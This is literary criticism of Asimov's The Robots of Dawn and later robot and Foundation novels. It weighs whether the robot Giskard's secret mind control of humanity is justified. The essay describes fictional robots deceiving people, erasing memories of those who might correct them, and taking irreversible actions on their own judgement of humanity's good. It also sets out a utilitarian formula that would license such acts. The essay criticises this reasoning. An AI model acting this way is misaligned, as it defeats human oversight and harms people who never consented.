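| On the ship, Giskard assures Baley that they are landing on Aurora before he can ask | Giskard knew the question already |
| Baley means to ask Giskard about Jander and doesn't | Giskard suppressed the question |
| Fastolfe keeps telling the legend of a mind-reading robot, and insists that it is impossible | He may half-know what Giskard is, and Giskard prompts the denials |
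| Vasilia experimented with Giskard's programming as a girl | She gave him his powers |
| Giskard finds Baley unconscious in a dark wood full of warm animals | He could detect a human mind among them |
| Amadiro calls Jander Gladia's husband | He has been talking to Jander |

The reader has an advantage over Baley, because Giskard can blur Baley's memory of the ship but not the reader's. A reader who notices that Giskard reads minds can work out that he may know whatever Fastolfe knows, and so that Fastolfe is not the only suspect. The politics also supply a motive.

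The clues that Giskard can alter minds as well as read them are weaker. The robot in the legend, Herbie from "Liar!", could only read them. Baley's unasked question hints that Giskard can do more, but it looks just like ordinary forgetfulness. A reader also could not reasonably deduce that Giskard arranged the whole investigation, which astonishes Baley himself. Asimov gives readers enough clues to work out who destroyed Jander and that the motive was to stop Amadiro, but he leaves the rest for the confession.

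A telepathic culprit also comes close to the kind of cheating that John Campbell had warned about. Asimov narrowly avoids it by introducing telepathy early, as a legend that everyone in the story dismisses.

Critics disagree about how well Asimov handles the mystery. Langford admired the novel's "skilled display of pacing and plotting" and enjoyed watching the crime gradually unravel. Kirkus Reviews found the sleuthing talky and sometimes implausible. Brian Clegg (2024), reviewing the book for the Popular Science Books blog, called the conversations "interminable" and full of niggling detail. All three are responding to the way Asimov hides evidence in talk. Amadiro's slip is well plotted because it is one word in a very long interview, but that length can also be tedious.

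The charge of implausibility is harder to answer, since Baley agrees with it. He wins because Amadiro, an experienced politician, panics, and because a hostile Chairman keeps giving an Earthman one more chance. A generous reader might suspect Giskard of helping, since he has already influenced the Chairman once. But Giskard never says he helped, so the scene's plausibility depends on Amadiro's panic.

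Clegg also complains that the ending is less about solving the crime than about preparing for psychohistory, which makes the book "more of a bridge than an entity in its own right". He is right about the last few pages, where Giskard's thoughts on the laws of human behaviour explain nothing about Jander's destruction. But the rest of Giskard's confession is part of this novel's own story, because he destroyed Jander partly to find out whether people like Baley could ever leave Earth, a question Baley asks himself in the opening chapters.

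## Is Giskard's secret control of humans justified?

By the end of the novel, Giskard is secretly steering the future of the human race, and Baley, the only human who knows, has promised to keep quiet. Baley accepts this arrangement, though he complains about much else on Aurora, and Asimov treats it as a happy ending.

### The case for Giskard

Giskard wants nothing for himself. He takes no office and keeps working as a household servant. He is also careful with people. Although Amadiro was the one doing wrong, Giskard destroyed a robot rather than risk injuring Amadiro's mind. Gladia and Fastolfe already had good reasons to think of Baley, so Giskard only had to nudge them to send for him. A human politician with the same abilities would probably have used them more freely.

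Giskard's interference also prevented a change that might have been permanent. With Jander's design and the votes he would have gained from Fastolfe's disgrace, Amadiro could have sent out robots to fill the Galaxy with copies of Aurora, and probably no one could have called them back. Giskard could not stay neutral either, because the First Law forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction. Few readers would blame a human servant who overheard Amadiro and secretly thwarted his plans.

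Giskard's best argument is for secrecy. He believes that knowing about his power would harm people, and he may well be right. If Aurorans learned that a robot in Fastolfe's house could alter minds, they would doubt every decision anyone had made near it, including the new treaty with Earth, and they would probably destroy Giskard. Worse, a roboticist who found out what Vasilia did to him when she was a girl could do the same to a robot with a less scrupulous owner.

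The friendships between humans and robots in these books also make it easy to trust Giskard. In the thesis *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Chatterjee reads the robot novels as a search for an ideal relationship between humans and robots, based on empathy and equality from both sides. This describes Baley's relationship with Daneel rather well, but it fits his relationship with Giskard less well, because by the end of their talk under the tree Giskard has decided what Baley will want to say for the rest of his life.

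### Gladia's grief against the Galaxy

The First Law protects Gladia but not Jander, who was a robot, and Giskard could read minds, so he almost certainly foresaw her grief. Fastolfe nearly lost his career and his life's work. Baley spent much of the visit ill or frightened and collapsed in a storm. If hurt feelings count as harm, as they do for every robot in the novel, Giskard harmed at least three people.

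Fastolfe's rules for close cases disfavor active harm and untruth, so they count against Giskard, who acted and then hid what he had done. His actions are therefore justified only if they prevent a much larger harm. The only one large enough is harm to the people who will live on the new worlds, nearly all of whom are not yet born.

The First Law does not specify whether "a human being" includes someone who may exist in a thousand years. Suppose that it does. Asimov gives no formula, but a robot might reason that it may act when

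*p* × *n* × *b* > *w* × *h*

where *h* is the harm it does now, *w* is the extra weight on active harm, *n* is the number of future people, *b* is the benefit to each, and *p* is the chance that the plan works. Let Gladia's grief be 1 and let active harm count ten times over. If a trillion future people each gain only a thousandth of what she lost, the plan needs a chance of just over one in a hundred million. A chance of one in a hundred thousand would be about enough to justify doing the same to a thousand people.

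With numbers like these, the First Law hardly restrains a robot. Baley saw the danger years earlier. In a line from *The Caves of Steel* that Clarke quotes, he cynically rewords the Law to let a robot hurt someone if it can prove "it is for the human being's ultimate good after all".

The sum does not even favour Giskard's side, since Amadiro also wants to fill the Galaxy with people and expects them to be comfortable. The two plans would produce different people. Those born on Earth-settled worlds would never have existed under Amadiro's plan, so they would not have been worse off under it. Giskard has to claim that one future is better than the other, which is what Fastolfe and Amadiro were arguing about in public.

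Giskard also had a gentler way to stop the tests. He nudged Fastolfe into proposing Baley, so he could presumably have nudged him into wanting Jander back from Gladia's house and out of Amadiro's reach. Gladia would have been unhappy, but Jander would still have been working. Amadiro might have found another way to get the design. For Giskard, though, the main drawback was that Baley would have had nothing to investigate.

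Stopping Amadiro can be defended as an emergency measure. But Giskard also let Gladia and Fastolfe suffer partly because he wanted an Earthman to study, and this is the weakest part of the case for him. Vasilia accused her father, Fastolfe, of destroying Jander to see how a human being would react. She was wrong about Fastolfe, but her accusation came close to describing Giskard, the robot she loved.

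### Who could correct him?

Giskard based his judgement of Earth on a close study of one man, Baley, who is hardly typical because he is one of the few adults on Earth who go outside for practice. If Giskard was wrong to generalise from him to the rest of Earth's people, nobody could have told him so.

The argument before the Chairman was flawed, but it corrected at least one mistake when Baley pointed out a threat to the humaniform design that Fastolfe had overlooked. Nobody can correct Giskard's mistakes this way, because people do not know he is controlling them, and if they begin to suspect it, he can remove their wish to ask about it.

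In the second part of his study, published in January 1994, Clarke concludes from this that the Laws would permit a mind-reading robot to make people forget about it, since learning of it would alarm them and alarm is a harm. The same argument would apply to a robot whose plans were going badly. In discussing how robots might command other robots, Clarke also observes that in successful, long-lived systems no member has the final word, because each is subject to review by another.

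Baley comes closest to being a check on Giskard, but he does not act as one. He hears Giskard's confession too late to change anything, and he will not tell anyone else. Within minutes of learning that Giskard can change people's feelings, he also gets the robot to make sure that Gladia accepts Gremionis. Like Giskard, Baley means well, but neither of them thinks of asking her.

Clarke notes the novel's remark that Auroran history became "almost soporific" as it went on, and Giskard himself believes that the Aurorans live behind invisible walls. His belief makes his secret control of humans harder to excuse, because people whose choices a hidden robot has arranged are also confined in a way they cannot see. Giskard could answer that he only makes it possible for Earth's people to emigrate and leaves the choice to them. That is roughly what he promises in the 1983 novel, but according to Fandom,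 he later reprogrammed robots on Earth to make its officials more favorable to emigration.

### The Machines that Susan Calvin trusted

Asimov had already written a defence of this kind of control. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four computers called the Machines run the economy of a united Earth. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, worries because they seem to be making small mistakes. A canal is behind schedule, and a steel producer has made too much. When he asks a Machine why, it replies that the matter admits of no explanation.

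Calvin works out that the people who suffer from the mistakes belong to a society that opposes the Machines, and that the Machines are easing them out of positions where they could do damage. She says the Machines have extended the First Law from single human beings to humanity, and that they harm individuals as little as possible, by taking away a job or a promotion. They keep this secret because the truth would hurt people's pride. Clarke instead thinks the mistakes are meant to make people believe the Machines are fallible.

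In *The Zeroth Law of Robotics and the Robot Unconscious*, Shapiro dates the Zeroth Law to this story for that reason. Calvin's wording is nearly the same as the Zeroth Law's, but she presents it as an interpretation of the First Law. Asimov did not make it a separate law, with priority over the other three, until 1985. Robohub more accurately says that the story foreshadows the law.

Byerley is horrified and complains that humanity has lost control of its future. Calvin, who is delighted, has a good answer. She says humanity never had control, because wars, weather and economic forces that nobody understood had always determined what happened, and the Machines at least work for humanity's good.

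Calvin's answer overlooks that people can study the weather and the economy and get better at understanding them, because neither changes its behaviour to hide from them as the Machines do. The Machines are still easier to defend than Giskard, because humans built them to manage the economy and consult them openly, and the Machines do not make Calvin and Byerley forget the secret when they discover it.

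Reger (2025), in *Political Centralization in the Asimovian Canon*, connects the story with Asimov's lifelong belief in larger and more central governments. In a 1987 editorial, Asimov wrote that either a distant official or a local bully was bound to govern him, and "I vote for the distant bureaucrat". That preference is sensible for a citizen who can vote, find out who the bureaucrat is and complain about him. Giskard's secret control leaves people without these options.

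### The Zeroth Law

*The Robots of Dawn* contains no Zeroth Law, and psychohistory is only an idea that Giskard has planted in Fastolfe's mind. But readers in 1983 knew psychohistory well from the Foundation stories of the 1940s, in which the mathematician Hari Seldon uses it to foresee the fall of a galactic empire and shorten the dark age that will follow. Asimov was telling them that a robot had thought of it before Seldon.

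Asimov properly joined his Robot and Foundation series in *Robots and Empire* (1985). His friends Lester and Judy-Lynn del Rey, both science fiction editors, thought his readers would prefer to keep the series separate, but his editors at Doubleday encouraged him to join them. The story takes place about two centuries after *The Robots of Dawn*, when Baley and Fastolfe are dead and Gladia owns Daneel and Giskard. Emigrants from Earth, known as Settlers, already live on many new worlds.

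On his deathbed, Baley told Daneel that one human life is a thread in a tapestry and that the tapestry matters more. Daneel reflects on this and arrives at the Zeroth Law, under which a robot may not harm humanity or, through inaction, let it come to harm. The First Law now applies only where it does not conflict with the Zeroth Law.

Vasilia, who has finally realised what Giskard is and wants him back, objects when she hears Daneel state the new law. She says humanity is an abstraction that nobody can point to in the way they can point to a person and see that he is hurt. Daneel later answers that Giskard can sense the hum of all the minds on Earth, and that one can imagine a similar hum from the whole Galaxy, so a robot can point to humanity after all. This is ingenious but misses half the objection, because sensing that humanity is there doesn't tell a robot what would be good for it.

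Vasilia never makes this reply, because Giskard has altered her mind to make her forget his powers. She was the only human to argue with the robots about their new law, and they went ahead without her.

Giskard himself has doubts. He tells Daneel that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties, and the Zeroth Law with "vague groups and probabilities". He then has to apply the Zeroth Law. Amadiro, still trying to ruin Earth, has come there with a younger roboticist, Levular Mandamus, and a device that will speed up the natural radioactivity of the planet's crust. Amadiro wants this to happen within years, and Giskard damages Amadiro's mind to stop him. Mandamus then says he would prefer to spread the process over many decades. Giskard lets him do it and removes his memory of it. He reasons that as Earth slowly becomes uninhabitable, its people will have to spread through the Galaxy,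 and they will be stronger for it.

Reger describes this as a conclusion that both robots reach, but the decision is Giskard's. It goes far beyond anything he proposed to Baley. In 1983 he wanted to help people who were longing to leave Earth, and two centuries later those people have left. The ones who remain are largely those who want to stay, as Baley's wife did, and he is driving them out of their homes without asking or telling them. (Asimov also had a practical reason. Earth is radioactive in his novel *Pebble in the Sky* (1950), and critics had pointed out that a nuclear war bad enough to cause this would have killed everyone.)

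The decision kills Giskard because his brain cannot reconcile the certain harm to Amadiro and to Earth with a benefit to humanity that he can only guess at. Before he freezes, he passes his powers to Daneel. Dave Langford, reviewing the book for *White Dwarf* in January 1987, thought the new law amounted to the principle that the end justifies the means, and was surprised that Asimov did not seem worried by it. Giskard's death suggests that Asimov had some worry, but Giskard dies of uncertainty, still believing that he was probably right, and the later books do not show that he was wrong.

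Clarke is more worried than Asimov. He thinks the revised laws encourage robots to treat people as a parent treats children, and he notices that in the sequel humans have become something like the robots' playthings. The robots there conclude that choosing between groups of humans will not be enough, and that "we must be able to shape". Earlier writers had imagined robots seizing power by violence, but Clarke argues that Asimov's robots would not need violence because they already decide what the words in their laws mean. For example, two robots in "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974) consider which human beings most deserve obedience and choose each other.

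Some writers on present-day AI have taken up the Zeroth Law. Dongre (2025), in *Opaque Benevolence*, complains that AI assistants follow instructions their users can neither read nor challenge, and calls this technological paternalism. Dongre also thinks these systems protect the user in front of them at the expense of everyone else, against the spirit of the Zeroth Law, and wants them to weigh the wider good openly. Dongre contrasts them with Asimov's robots, whose conflicts are at least visible. Readers can see those conflicts, but the people of Aurora know less about Giskard than most users know about their software. *Judgement after Automation* (2024) argues that judgement belongs to systems that include both humans and machines, rather than to a single mind. Giskard consults only Daneel, so he would fail by that standard too.

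### Daneel's twenty thousand years

Daneel adapts to the Zeroth Law and survives. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), the traveller Golan Trevize finds him living inside the Moon, about twenty thousand years old, and learns that he has been guiding history the whole time. In *Prelude to Foundation* (1988), Daneel, in disguise, persuades Seldon to turn psychohistory into a working science. None of this was in the 1983 novel. The essay *Forward and Backward with the Foundation* recalls the first news of Daneel's return as a sign that Asimov had lost his mind, since the original Foundation stories have no robots in them, but describes coming to accept that he had changed what the series was about.

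Psychohistory is meant to turn the robots' guesses into calculations, supplying the *p* that Giskard did not have. Daneel still finds it inadequate, so he also founds Gaia, a planet whose inhabitants share one mind, and hopes to extend it to the whole Galaxy as "Galaxia". He explains that if humanity became a single organism, it would no longer be an abstraction, and a robot could tell when it was hurt. Vasilia had objected that the law did not fit human beings, and Daneel's solution is to change human beings to fit the law.

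Daneel does at least let a human decide. In *Foundation's Edge*, Trevize must choose between Galaxia and rule by either of Seldon's two Foundations, and he chooses Galaxia. Reger finds much to like in the result, because the members of Gaia keep their individual awareness and nobody rules them as an emperor would. But Trevize makes the choice on behalf of quadrillions of people, and he is given only three options.

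Käkelä (2017), in *Lectio praecursoria*, an introduction to a doctoral thesis on Asimov, calls this pattern "guardianship". People in the stories resent being managed, so Asimov usually hides the managers better, often behind a group that someone else controls. In *Managing and Manipulating History*, Käkelä adds that there is always a crisis to justify the manipulation. It solves the problem until another crisis arrives, and everyone outside the elite goes on living in a future that someone else has decided. Giskard's career follows this pattern closely, since he stops Amadiro in one book and has to stop him again in the next.

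### Bear and Brin reply

After Asimov's death in 1992, his estate authorised three more Foundation novels, by Gregory Benford, Greg Bear and David Brin. Bear and Brin both question Daneel's rule. Bear has written elsewhere that Asimov himself found a way round the Three Laws with the Zeroth Law. In Bear's *Foundation and Chaos* (1998), robots called Calvinians reject the Zeroth Law and oppose Daneel. One of Daneel's own agents, Lodovik Trema, begins to doubt him after an accident in space frees Trema from the Laws altogether. The device is clever because it suggests that Daneel's confidence in his plan may be only another effect of his programming.

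Brin's *Foundation's Triumph* (1999) gives Daneel a better excuse. Whole planets keep breaking out in what the characters call chaos, which begins as a burst of remarkable creativity, according to Asimov Reviews' *Foundation's Triumph*. Publishers Weekly's *Foundation's Triumph* review calls it a mental disease and describes humans as "impotent, amnesiac creator-gods" whose robots run things. If the disease is real, people may need a guardian. But a guardian who treats outbreaks of creativity as an illness will end up with a Galaxy much like Aurora, the outcome Giskard set out to prevent.

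Olson, reviewing *Foundation's Triumph* for the New England Science Fiction Association, argues that Daneel means well but is mistaken. Daneel looks for the safest path for the species instead of the best one, Olson says, and the Laws leave him unable to tell the difference. This seems right, but it applies only partly to Giskard, because sending short-lived people out into the Galaxy without robots was not the safe choice. Daneel inherited Giskard's powers and methods, but not his willingness to let people take risks.

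Brin's sharpest criticism comes from Dors Venabili, a robot who was Seldon's wife. In a passage that Switzer's review of *Foundation's Triumph* quotes, she accepts that humanity's good outweighs any individual's and thinks the Calvinians were wrong. But she is upset that Giskard and Daneel went ahead "without consulting any humans at all". This is slightly unfair, since Baley heard part of the plan and Vasilia heard the principle behind it, though Giskard made sure that neither could ever raise it with anyone else.

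At the end of the book, Seldon bets Daneel that his Foundations will still matter and that people will remain individuals, even after Galaxia. Bewildering Stories complains that Brin restates these problems without getting much further. However, Asimov's own books contain some evidence for Seldon's side. They quote from an *Encyclopedia Galactica* published on the Foundation's home planet about five centuries after Trevize made his choice, and a galaxy with a single mind would have little use for an encyclopedia.
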